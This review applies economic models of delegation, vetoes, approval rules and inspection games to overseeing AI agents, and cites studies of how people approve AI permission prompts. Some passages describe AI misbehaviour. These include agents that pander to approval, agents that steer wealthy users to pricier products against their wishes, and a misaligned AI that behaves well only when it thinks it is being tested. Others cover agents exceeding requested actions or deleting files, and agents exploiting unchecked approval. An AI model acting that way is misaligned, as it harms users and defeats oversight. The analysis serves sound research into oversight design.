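Garfagnini and colleagues also consider a principal who has her own information, such as a bank whose underwriters have studied the borrower. Pure advice is strictly better in this case than letting the agent decide after she has seen her own evidence, because she can follow his recommendation when her evidence is mixed and overrule it when her evidence is strong.

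Requiring both parties to vote yes is worse than either pure advice or full delegation. The agent knows that his vote counts only if the principal also votes yes, which would mean she has favourable evidence, so he can be less careful. A person who approves an AI agent's actions on the basis of her own knowledge could face the same problem if the agent has learned to rely on her to catch mistakes.

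### Disagreeing about whether to act at all

In the standard model, the agent and the principal disagree about one thing, and more disagreement makes communication harder. In *Countervailing Conflicts of Interest in Delegation Games*, Chiba and Leong (2023) add a second disagreement and find that the two can offset each other.

In one example, a city asks an outside adviser whether to build a bridge or a pool. Only one would succeed, each is equally likely to be the one, and the adviser's evidence about which is right 70 percent of the time. The city pays the cost, which both learn after the adviser speaks but before the city decides. The adviser pays nothing, so he always wants to build something, and full delegation is therefore never the city's best choice.

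Suppose a successful bridge is worth 1 to the city and a successful pool 0.3. Pure advice is then useless, because even if the adviser honestly favoured the pool, the city would expect 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 from the pool and 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 from the bridge. It would therefore build the bridge or nothing.

Under a veto, the city cannot switch to the bridge when the adviser proposes the pool, so it approves the pool if the pool costs less than 0.21. Recommending the pool can now change the outcome. But an adviser who values the two projects exactly as the city does will still propose the bridge every time, which economists call pandering, because the city is willing to pay more for the bridge and so is more likely to approve it.

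An adviser who likes pools can be more honest, because his larger gain from a successful pool can offset its lower chance of approval. If a successful bridge is worth 1 to him, he reports his evidence truthfully when a successful pool is worth between about 1.4 and 7.8. The city's expected payoff is then 7 percent higher than under pure advice. If a successful pool is worth more than about 10.9 to him, he always proposes one, and the city gets only 9 percent of what it would get under pure advice. In this example, a veto therefore works best when the adviser's bias is moderate.

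When the adviser bears the same cost as the city, a veto is at least as good as pure advice. Even then, increasing the adviser's bias does not consistently favor either a veto or full delegation.

An AI agent could pander in the same way. If users approve small code changes more readily than large ones, and the agent's training rewarded approval, it may propose a small change even when the evidence favours a large one. The user's veto would then distort the agent's proposals even if the agent had no other bias.

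### When the agent is an AI

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a person should let an AI system decide for her if its values may differ from hers. They compare full delegation with deciding alone and do not model a veto. Whether she should delegate depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how well its values match hers, and its reach, meaning the decisions and options it can access.

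To be willing to delegate every possible decision to an AI, a principal must trust its beliefs completely, even if it shares her values. This means that whenever she learns that the AI expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she comes to expect at least that amount too. If the AI's values may differ from hers, she must also agree with its preferences between actions once she learns its beliefs and values. If these conditions aren't met, there is some decision she would rather make herself.

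Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. If she decides alone, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can look in another box first, which rules out one of the three values. If he shared her values, he would get her 2.33. But half the time he values the contents at 4 more than she does, and half the time at 3 less. He then opens some boxes that he should leave closed and leaves others closed that he should open, and she gets 1.92. Bob's misalignment costs her slightly more than his information is worth, so she should not delegate. (The paper's own scores show a wider gap because they leave out some of Bob's correct decisions.)

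Reach can reverse this conclusion. In another example, Alice can choose from three boxes, and she gets 0.67 on average if she chooses well. Bob can choose from the same three and two better ones, and his average is 1.90. She should let him choose even if he keeps 1 for himself each time. An AI's reach can also make things worse. Herrmann and colleagues mention that it might include sophisticated ways of manipulating people.

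Models like Dessein's have been criticized as unrealistic for AI because they assume the principal knows the agent's bias. Not knowing it can increase her loss. Suppose an agent's bias is 0 with 80 percent probability and 0.5 otherwise. The average bias is 0.1, but her expected loss under full delegation is 0.0500, five times as much as with a known bias of 0.1, because the loss grows with the square of the bias. Capping the agent's actions at 0.9 would cut the expected loss to 0.0287. Garfagnini and colleagues cite a 2000 result by Ottaviani that uncertainty about the bias can make pure advice better than full delegation, the reverse of Dessein's ranking.

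The bias may also depend on the user. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) considers personal AI agents that recommend more expensive products to people they infer to be wealthy, even when a user has asked them not to. A user who does not know how wealthy the agent thinks she is cannot correct its proposals by subtracting a fixed amount. Her apparent wealth also suggests how much she would agree to pay, so the agent has some of the power of a proposer who knows her acceptance set.

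The paper looks only at how an agent's recommendations change with the information it receives, and does not assume that the agent has intentions or a utility function. Economic models assume more, because they predict that an agent will change its proposals when the principal gains a veto. An AI model whose training did not involve refusals may keep proposing what it would have done without a veto. In the standard model with a default of 0 and a bias of 0.1, the principal would then do better than under full delegation, because she could refuse the few proposals that were worse for her than the default.

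A principal can also test an AI in ways that would be impractical with a person. Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2026) cites a proposal from *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, to test the AI before delegating. The AI faces many tasks without knowing which are real. The 2025 version of *Friend or Foe* explains that if the AI cannot fully remember past tasks and the principal can run enough tests, she gets the same outcome as with an aligned AI. A misaligned AI either gives itself away eventually or behaves well to avoid detection. The method would fail if the AI could recognise a test.

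Fudenberg and Liang study a principal who cannot find out whether the AI is aligned or check its individual decisions. Suppose a treatment helps 40 percent of patients and harms the rest, with a payoff of 1 for each patient it helps and −1 for each it harms. If the principal gives the AI all the patients' data and lets it choose which 40 percent to treat, the average payoff per patient could range from −0.40 to 0.40. She can instead withhold data that would identify patients who are almost certain to be harmed, so that everyone the AI selects has at least a 20 percent chance of benefiting. If she also lets it treat only 25 percent of patients, the average payoff could range from −0.15 to 0.25. Together, these limits lower the best possible payoff by 0.15 but reduce the worst possible loss by 0.25.

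People may also value control for its own sake, which none of these calculations include. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiations in which people could use AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate, offers only suggestive evidence that people may avoid full delegation because they would lose the decision, even when delegating would earn them more. If so, some users will want an approval gate even where full delegation would give them better outcomes.

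## Approval rules announced in advance

A principal with a veto can judge each proposal when it arrives and accept whatever she prefers to the default. Or she can announce beforehand which proposals she will accept, and keep to that rule. Under the rule, she will sometimes have to refuse a proposal she prefers to the default. She can still do better overall, because an agent who knows the rule will look for a proposal that satisfies it.

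In the standard model, every action is available and only the agent knows the state, whereas here only the agent knows which options exist. A user who asks her dot for a hotel room in a busy week doesn't know which rooms are free, but she can judge what a room is worth to her once the dot proposes it.

### Two rooms

Suppose the agent finds two rooms. Each is worth between 0 and 1 to the principal, every value is equally likely, and the two values are independent. The agent prefers one of the rooms for reasons unrelated to what the principal wants. A refusal is worth 0 to her.

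- **She accepts anything better than a refusal.** The agent proposes his favourite, which from her point of view is a random room, so she gets 0.50 on average.
- **She commits to accept only rooms worth at least 1/3.** Each room fails this bar with probability 1/3, so both fail with probability 1/9. Otherwise he proposes a room that passes, and such rooms are worth 2/3 on average. She gets 8/9 × 2/3, or 0.593.
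- **She sees both rooms and chooses herself.** The better room is worth less than v with probability v², so its average value is the integral of v × 2v from 0 to 1, which is 0.667.

With a bar of t, at least one room passes with probability 1 − t², and the room he proposes is then worth (1 + t)/2 on average. Her expected payoff is the product of these, which is highest at t = 1/3. At that bar, her expected loss from refusing a room worth exactly 1/3 equals her expected gain. If the other room fails the bar, which happens a third of the time, she loses 1/3 by refusing. If the other room passes but the agent likes it less, which also happens a third of the time, refusing makes him propose that room instead. It is worth 2/3 on average, so she gains 1/3.

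The more options the agent has, the higher the principal should set the bar for approval. A principal who accepts anything gets only 0.50, however many options the agent has.

| Options the agent finds | Best bar | Principal's average with that bar | Average if she chooses herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.738 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.828 | 0.909 |

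All of the gain comes from how the agent responds to the bar. If he proposed his favourite of the two rooms whatever the bar and gave up when she refused, the bar of 1/3 would lower her average to 0.444. If he proposed the other room after a refusal, she would get 0.593 again, even without telling him the rule, as long as she applied it to both proposals.

### Which good projects to forbid

*A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2008) is the standard treatment of this problem. It starts from a dispute about mergers. Some economists think a regulator should allow any merger that raises the combined gains of firms and consumers, but most regulators block mergers that harm consumers.

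Suppose a firm could make either of two mergers. The first would earn it 10 and cost consumers 4, for a total gain of 6. The second would earn it 6 and benefit consumers by 3, for a total gain of 9. If the regulator allows any merger with a positive total, the firm will propose the first, because it is more profitable. If he blocks mergers that harm consumers, the firm will propose the second, which has the higher total. The stricter standard can therefore be better even for a regulator who cares only about the total. But if the first merger is the only one possible, he will block it and forgo the total gain of 6.

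In their model, the agent has a random number of projects, each of which gives him a payoff u and the principal a payoff v. She can verify both payoffs once he proposes a project, but she never sees the projects he doesn't propose. (In a more general version, she also gives some weight to his payoff.) Her best rule is to accept a project if v is at least r(u), a threshold that depends on the agent's payoff. A project exactly at the threshold is worth as much to her as what she would expect to get by forbidding it, given that it is the agent's favourite among those she permits.

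For the two rooms, suppose a room's value to the agent, u, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Let r(u) be the bar for a room worth u to the agent, and let x(u) be the probability that a room either gives the agent less than u or fails the bar. Under Armstrong and Vickers's condition, x(u) × (1 − r(u))² is the same for every u. The resulting bar rises from 0 for rooms the agent barely wants to 0.34 in the middle and 0.45 for the rooms he wants most. It gives the principal 0.600, slightly more than the 0.593 from a single bar.

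The bar starts at 0 because an agent who proposes a room he barely wants has no other room that the principal permits. If he proposes the room he wants most, the other room may well be permitted too, and its expected value to her is 0.45, counting 0 when it isn't.

Armstrong and Vickers prove that if the agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from, the principal should forbid some projects she would like and permit none that she would dislike. She should be more lenient if she gives more weight to the agent's payoff and, under regularity conditions, stricter if the agent has more projects. In one example, where the firm has four possible mergers on average, a regulator who wants the highest total gain should block exactly those mergers that harm consumers. In their slides *Merger Policy with Merger Choice*, Nocke and Whinston find that the regulator should demand a larger gain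 for consumers when the merging firms are larger.

The same reasoning suggests that a chief executive should reject some investments that return more than the cost of capital. Many firms do set a higher hurdle, but the reason may not be that managers choose which projects to propose. In *Project Development with Delegated Bargaining*, Barry, Carlin and colleagues (2024) argue that a high hurdle helps a firm bargain with the other parties to a project, and their survey of chief financial officers is consistent with this explanation.

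A strict rule can also discourage the agent from searching. In the example with two rooms, his expected payoff is 0.667 if the principal accepts anything and 0.519 if she sets the bar at 1/3. If the effort of searching lowers his payoff by 0.6, he won't search under the higher bar, and she gets nothing. The highest single bar that keeps him searching is 0.17, which gives her an expected payoff of 0.568. Armstrong and Vickers find that when search takes effort, the principal may want to permit some projects that are bad for her.

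### A guarantee that holds for any agent

Armstrong and Vickers's rule requires the principal to know a lot about what the agent wants. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, show that she can get at least half of what she would get by choosing herself, whatever the agent's preferences, if she approves only options that meet a suitable minimum value to her. She can set this minimum without knowing his preferences, but she needs to know how many options he examines and how their values to her are distributed.

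The result comes from a problem in which a gambler sees prizes one at a time and must take or leave each before seeing the next, while a prophet knows all the prizes and takes the best. A prophet inequality guarantees that the gambler can average at least a certain share of what the prophet gets. Samuel-Cahn proved in 1984 that the gambler can average at least half of what the prophet gets by setting one threshold in advance and taking the first prize that passes it.

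Suppose the agent's options are lined up with his favourite first. He will propose the first one that clears the bar, which is also the one the gambler would take. The gambler's guarantee holds for any order of the prizes, so the principal has the same guarantee whatever the agent prefers.

The proof is short if the values are continuous:

1. Set the bar θ so that the best option passes it with probability 1/2.
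2. Let S be the sum, over all options, of the average amount by which each exceeds θ, counting 0 when it doesn't. A principal who chose for herself would get at most θ + S.
3. With the bar, she gets at least θ half the time, which contributes θ/2.
4. If only one option passes, the agent has to propose it, so she also gets its excess over θ. For any given option, the others all fail with probability at least 1/2, and this doesn't depend on the option's own value. These cases contribute at least S/2.
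5. Her total is therefore at least half of θ + S.

A bar chosen this way can be too cautious. For the two rooms, it is 0.707 and gives the principal 0.427, less than she would get by accepting anything. It protects her against an agent whose preferences oppose hers. If he always preferred the room that was worse for her, she would get 0.333 by accepting anything and 0.423 with this bar, but the bar of 1/3 would give her 0.543.

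No rule that simply accepts or refuses each proposal can guarantee the principal more than half of what she would get on average by choosing for herself. Suppose the agent always has an option worth 1 to her and has a 1 percent chance of also having one worth 100, which the agent likes less. If she accepts the option worth 1, the agent always proposes it and she gets 1. If she refuses it, she gets 100 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise, which is also 1 on average. If she could choose for herself, she would average 1.99.

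Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove stronger guarantees when the agent's preferences are unrelated to the principal's. A single approval threshold then guarantees the principal 63 percent of what they would get with full knowledge, and a threshold that rises with the agent's gain guarantees about 74.5 percent if there are many options.

Refusing at random can also help, as in Hu and Lei's example. If the ordinary option is worth 2 to the agent and the rare one is worth 1, the principal can commit to accepting the ordinary one 49 percent of the time. The agent then proposes the rare one whenever he has it, and the principal gets 1.485 on average. But if the rare option is worth almost nothing to him, she has to refuse the ordinary one almost always, and the advantage disappears. *Delegated Stochastic Probing* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2020) likewise finds that random acceptance improves some cases but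 not the worst one.

### Bundles and rival agents

An agent often proposes several things at once. *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent may choose any two of three items. Two are worth 1 each to the principal, and the third is worth 12 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise. The agent prefers the two safe items, so the principal gets 2. If she announces that she will accept at most one safe item, he adds the third whenever it is worth 12, and her average rises to 4. If she knew the third item's value and chose for herself, she would average 4.75.

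Reserving places in this way lets the principal secure half of the full-knowledge outcome when the limit is a number of items, or any of a wider class called matroids. The previous guarantee was a quarter. Other limits, such as a budget that items use up at different rates, are harder. A 2026 paper by the same researchers, *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds*, raises the guarantee for these from 11 to 41 percent and shows that no rule can guarantee more than about 48 percent.

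Competition between agents can replace a rule announced in advance. If two agents each found one of the two rooms and both had to propose, the principal would see both rooms and get 0.667 without committing to a rule. *ALIGN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. Several models each submit an answer, and another model ranks the answers and picks one. The paper proves that, with the same total number of candidate answers, the principal does at least as well with several comparable agents as with one. This result requires that the agents' preferences are not opposed to the principal's.

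With a single agent, the principal has to know roughly how much the options are likely to be worth. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) note in their annotated reading list, *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, that a rule chosen without knowing how values are distributed cannot guarantee a fixed share. A bar of 10 is useless if every option is worth less than 10 or if every option is worth more. A principal who deals with the same agent repeatedly can learn the distribution from earlier proposals.

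### Lists of permitted and forbidden actions

A list of pre-approved or forbidden actions is also a rule announced in advance, but it judges each action by its kind, not by its value in the case at hand. If the principal can verify value, she usually does better by setting a minimum value. Suppose there are ten kinds of action, each independently worth 1 with probability 10 percent and 0 otherwise, and the agent always prefers kinds later on the list. A principal who accepts only actions worth 1 gets 0.651 on average, the same as with full knowledge. If she can't verify value, she can only permit or forbid each kind. The agent then always takes the last kind she permits, and she gets 0.1 on average.

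*Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2022) models an agent whose payoff from an action is the action's value to the principal plus a fixed bias that the principal knows. The paper shows that by forbidding every action whose bias is above some cutoff, the principal can get at least a third of what the best possible list of allowed actions would give her. So a principal who can't check results should look first at which actions the agent favors too much, even if some of them are often useful. The guarantee requires the actions' values to be independent, and it fails if the agent also has an alternative of uncertain value that the principal can't forbid.

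Verifying an option's value may be possible but take time or money. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) points out that if the principal trusts the agent's account of that value, the agent can exaggerate it until she accepts. A rule such as "any purchase that saves money" then works only to the extent that she is willing to check the savings.

The principal also has to keep to the rule. If the agent says that neither room passes the bar of 1/3, she will be tempted to take one anyway, since even a poor room is better than none. If she could relent only when he was telling the truth, her average would rise from 0.593 to 0.611. But an agent who expects her to relent will claim that neither room passes whenever his favourite fails the bar, and her average will fall back to 0.50. Armstrong and Vickers acknowledge that their rule depends on her not renegotiating.

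If an AI agent can send every unlisted action to the user for approval, the list may no longer constrain it. If she approves anything she prefers to no action, the agent can ignore the list and propose what it prefers. Software that blocks every unlisted action prevents this, but it also blocks useful actions that nobody thought to list. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a compromise in which an agent acts freely inside a set of approved rules, asks at the boundary, and escalates or abstains outside them. The user would keep the benefit of commitment only if she held boundary cases to the same standard she used when she wrote the rules.

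Finally, the agent must not be able to misdescribe what it proposes. A single bar still works if the agent can make an option look worse than it is, because the agent gains nothing by doing so. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020) study an agent who can undersell an option but not oversell it. Armstrong and Vickers's rising bar is more vulnerable to dishonesty, because it gives the agent a reason to hide how much it wants an option. A list fails if the agent can present a forbidden action as a permitted one, so whoever enforces the list has to check what the action does, not only its label.

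Instead of setting a bar, the principal might demand two proposals and pick the better one. That works if she knows the agent has two real options. Otherwise, he can invent a decoy slightly worse than his favourite, as Armstrong and Vickers note a merging firm could.

A principal who leaves a useful action off a pre-approved list loses at most what that action was worth. But if she leaves a harmful action off a forbidden list, she may suffer all of the harm, and the agent is more likely to choose that action because she has forbidden what it would otherwise have done.

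Current AI models can follow a rule once someone has written it down. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three models decided correctly at least 97 percent of the time when a written policy settled the case. On a separate set of scenarios without such a policy, ten models matched the majority of human annotators only 51 to 73 percent of the time. The annotators often disagreed with one another too, so a user who leaves an agent to infer her rule may be asking for something that other people couldn't do either.

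## Whether the approver checks

The veto figures so far are for a principal who examines every proposal and needs no time or effort to do so. In practice, an approver may have to read a command, open a file or compare prices before she knows whether a proposal is good, and dozens more may be waiting. If she accepts without looking, the agent has in effect made the decision.

### Formal and real authority

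*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A chief executive has formal authority over her divisions' projects, but if she knows little about them and approves whatever the divisions send her, the divisions have real authority.

In their model, the principal and the agent each put effort into learning about a set of possible projects. A principal who learns about them picks the one she likes best. If she learns nothing, she accepts whatever an informed agent recommends, because his favourite is good for her on average and a project she picked blindly could be disastrous. Write E for the probability that she learns about the projects, e for the probability that he does, B for her profit from her own favourite, and α for the share of B that she expects from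 his favourite. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she gets

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

The second term covers cases where the agent has real authority. Since she would accept his recommendation anyway, raising E by one percentage point gains her only 1 percent of (1 − αe)B. She therefore investigates less when the agent is well informed, when he shares her aims, and when her time is scarce.

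Overload and urgency both leave the principal less time to check proposals. A superior with many subordinates can give little attention to each. Company directors who first see the annual report when they have to vote on it usually have to approve it. Aghion and Tirole show that the more urgent a decision is, the more likely the principal is to rubber-stamp it, and that if she trusts the agent enough, she should not check at all.

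Overload can even help the boss, because a subordinate works harder on his proposals when she is less likely to overrule him. Suppose B is 1, the agent also gets 1 from his favourite project, and effort subtracts e²/2 from his payoff and E² from hers. If α is 0.6, she learns about the projects 29 percent of the time and her payoff is 0.51. If overload doubles the amount subtracted for her effort to 2E², she learns about them only 12 percent of the time, but he is better informed and her payoff rises to 0.56. If α is 0.3, the same overload lowers her payoff from 0.35 to 0.31. The chance of refusal probably doesn't make an AI agent research a purchase less carefully, so an overloaded approver can't count on this benefit.

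An uninformed principal still has some power if the agent can prove what he knows. If some projects would harm her, she can refuse any proposal until he shows her that it wouldn't. For example, a user could refuse to let a coding agent delete a folder until it shows her a backup.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to companies that use AI to support management decisions. He argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers formally sign off. The managers judge only the options they see. Park adds that the AI's developer has already limited which recommendations the system will make, so part of the real authority may lie with an outside company.

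### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an approver can accept a proposal unread or first spend a dollar's worth of time checking it. The check helps only if the proposal is bad and she notices. She should therefore check if

chance of a bad proposal × share of bad ones caught × harm > cost of checking

Suppose that 0.1 percent of proposals are bad and that a check costs $1 and catches 90 percent of the bad ones. If a bad proposal does $2,000 of harm, a check saves 0.001 × 0.9 × $2,000, or $1.80 on average, which is more than it costs. If the harm is $500, a check saves only $0.45, and the approver should accept the proposal unread. Checking breaks even at a harm of about $1,111.

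She should count only the harm she can't easily undo. Overwriting a file does little harm if she has a backup. She should also allow for good proposals that she refuses by mistake. If a check wrongly stops 1 percent of good proposals, each worth $50, she loses about $0.50 per check. The check in the $2,000 case then saves her $1.30, which is still enough to justify checking.

A more reliable agent gives the approver less reason to check. Suppose the agent improves until only one proposal in 5,000 is bad. Checking a proposal that could do $2,000 of harm now costs $1 and saves $0.36 on average, so she stops. When she was checking, she missed a tenth of the bad proposals, which cost her an average of $0.20 per proposal. Now all of them get through and cost her $0.40 per proposal. The better agent does twice as much harm, but the approver is still better off overall because she no longer spends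 $1 on each check.

### When someone else bears the harm

This matters more if the approver doesn't bear the harm. An employee who approves commands without reading them saves her own time, while most of the damage from a bad command falls on her employer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict. In the model, a worker can do a task herself, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to the AI and not check. If she finds an error, she redoes the task.

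In the paper's main illustration, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Suppose the effort of doing the task herself reduces her payoff by 1.3, and she is so bad at spotting the AI's errors that checking isn't worthwhile. She gets 3.2 on average by doing the task herself and 3.1 by giving it to the AI, so she does it herself.

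If the AI's success rate rises to 66 percent, she gets 3.24 from giving it the task, and she stops doing the work. The task then succeeds 66 percent of the time instead of 75. The AI's improvement therefore lowers her employer's payoff from 7.1 to 5.2, given that success is worth 14 to the employer and failure is worth −12.

The change is abrupt because the worker's payoff changes in a straight line with the share of tasks she hands over, so she hands over all or none. This doesn't depend on laziness or on overestimating the AI, though overestimating it makes the problem worse. A worker who is good enough at spotting errors would hand over the task and check the AI's work. But Huang and colleagues find that a small improvement in this skill can do damage if it leads her to stop doing the work herself while her checks are still weak.

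One example applies the model to data on a clinician who read the same 38 cases with and without an AI's output. The clinician got every finding right in 17 cases alone and in 15 with the AI, while the AI alone did so in 14. Working with the AI took about a third less time. Under the model, the clinician caught only about 9 percent of the AI's errors, but the two-case difference between working alone and with the AI could easily be chance.

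### An agent that responds to being unchecked

In these calculations, the AI is equally likely to make a bad proposal whether or not anyone checks. An agent that gained from bad proposals would make more of them when checking stopped, and checking would then be worthwhile again. Economists call this an inspection game.

Suppose the agent makes bad proposals only on purpose. It gains 1 when a bad proposal gets through and loses 9 when the approver catches one, so it breaks even if she catches one in ten. Since a check catches 90 percent of bad proposals, she has to check 11.1 percent of all proposals for the agent to break even. If she checked more, the agent would never make a bad proposal and she would have no reason to check. If she checked less, every proposal would be bad and she would want to check them all.

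In equilibrium, the approver checks 11.1 percent of proposals, which she will do only if checking and not checking are equally good for her. If a bad proposal does $2,000 of harm and a check costs $1, the two are equally good when one proposal in 1,800 is bad.

| Situation | Share of proposals she checks | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 11.1% | 0.056% |
| Being caught costs the agent 18 instead of 9 | 5.8% | 0.056% |
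| A check costs her $2 instead of $1 | 11.1% | 0.111% |
| A bad proposal does $4,000 of harm | 11.1% | 0.028% |

Each party's behaviour depends on the other's payoffs. A heavier penalty for the agent leads the approver to check less and leaves the share of bad proposals unchanged. That share falls only if checking becomes easier or more rewarding for the approver.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same pattern in a model of two AI systems in training. One, the solver, answers questions, and the other, the auditor, decides whether to audit an answer. In equilibrium, the share of good answers is

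(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) ÷ (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

The solver's rewards don't appear in this formula. Agarwal and colleagues assume only that training makes rewarded behaviour more common, not that the models think about rewards. An AI agent at a user's approval gate doesn't learn from her refusals in this way unless its developer later trains it on them.

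The two models also don't reliably settle at the equilibrium. When the solver behaves well, the auditor has less reason to audit, and then the solver has less reason to behave well. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards during training. In experiments with a small model, this cut hallucinated answers to programming problems by up to 52 percent.

If the approver in the example promised to check slightly more than 11.1 percent of proposals at random, the agent would make no bad proposals, and checking would cost her about $0.11 per proposal. Without the promise, she loses $1.11 per proposal. Like the approval rules that a principal announces in advance, the promise is hard to keep, because after months of good proposals every check seems to waste a dollar.

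More checking improves the agent's behaviour here, but in Aghion and Tirole's model it makes the agent work less. They explain that in models of monitoring, both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, such as cheating on taxes, whereas in their model the agent's job is to find out what would be right. An approval gate for an AI agent may have to both deter known wrongs and keep the agent motivated to find out what would be right.

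### What people approve in Claude Code

The best data on how often people catch bad proposals come from Anthropic, which was about to replace most of its permission prompts with an automated check. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the coding agent's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval.

The 97 percent doesn't prove that users aren't reading. If one command in 1,000 were bad, a perfectly careful approver would approve 99.9 percent. Cameron and McCarty warn against judging a veto by how often its holder uses it, and that applies here too. The 39 percent doesn't show that people search plans for danger, either. A user can send a plan back with changes, so rejecting it often means only that she wants something different. But one plan covers many actions, so a minute spent reading it is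 more likely to be useful.

By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off. Users who wrote such broad rules or turned prompts off had chosen something close to full delegation.

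To measure detection directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it ran nothing dangerous.) The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The published counts imply this breakdown:

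| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the automated check, the testers would have stopped only six that the check missed. The testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same.

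Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database, compared with 2.4 percent of sessions with the automated check.

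These results come from Anthropic, which sells the product and published the data to support a change it was making. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the artificial codebase, so by the checking rule they had less reason to read than an engineer with access to a live database, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent comes from comparing different people. The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

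The flagged sessions are weaker evidence because they come only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Users also choose their own approval mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which alone could produce more harm in manually approved sessions.

None of this is likely to account for a gap of 75 percentage points on the planted commands. Willison (2026), in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the automated check is better than constantly asking people, but points out that it still misses 11 percent. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, especially about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

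People did much better in an experiment that no AI company ran. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who ruled on every action approved 40 percent of the overreaching ones.

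Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Answering all 18 prompts took less than two and a half minutes on average. Some approvals may also have been deliberate, since 30 of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight and may have been happy for it to do so. A user's chance of catching a bad proposal therefore depends heavily on the setting, and neither experiment reproduces a user's ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) makes the same criticism of the field, where most studies either use artificial checking tasks or collect no data.

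### Why people miss bad proposals

The 13.6 percent depends on both how many testers were checking and how often a check catches a dangerous command. If a check catches 90 percent of dangerous commands, only about 15 percent of the testers were checking. The figure would be the same if all of them were checking but caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. The right remedy depends on whether people miss bad proposals because they don't check or because their checks fail.

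An approver may accept a proposal without an effective check because of rational inattention, meaning she decides that checking isn't worth the effort. Another explanation is habituation, in which she pays less attention after many similar prompts and clicks without deciding anything. She may also lack information, so that she reads the prompt carefully and still can't tell what the action will do.

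Surveys support rational inattention. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48 percent reported reading them carefully, 34 percent skimming them and 21 percent approving by default. But 77 percent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 31 percent said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also said they matched their effort to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI.

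An approver can match her attention to the stakes only if she can tell what they are before she decides whether to read a prompt. If every prompt looks alike, she has to base that decision on the average harm across prompts. When nearly all prompts are harmless, she may reasonably leave them all unread, including one she would have refused at a glance. Rational inattention could therefore explain why testers missed even clearly dangerous commands.

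Some users choose in advance not to review the agent's actions at all. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which AI agents damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let this happen. The user's review of the agent's actions was a factor in 105 of the cases, and automatic approval was a cause in 80 of those. Some of these users had turned on a mode in which the agent runs without asking. Zhong and colleagues think such users accept the risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session.

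Whether that was a mistake depends partly on the harm. Among the reports that show whether the user could recover, the loss was at least partly permanent in 40 percent, took substantial work to repair in 29 percent and was easy to reverse in 31 percent. But people are more likely to post about an agent that wiped their drive than about one that ran unsupervised for months without trouble, so the reports can show how approval fails but not how often.

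The main evidence for habituation is the fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's experiment. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 34 percent also said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. However, an approver who is learning from experience would relax too. Suppose she starts out thinking that one prompt in ten is bad, and gives this guess as much weight as she would give to experience with ten prompts. After 50 good prompts in a row, she should think that only about one in 60 is bad, so by the checking rule she has a sixth as much reason to check.

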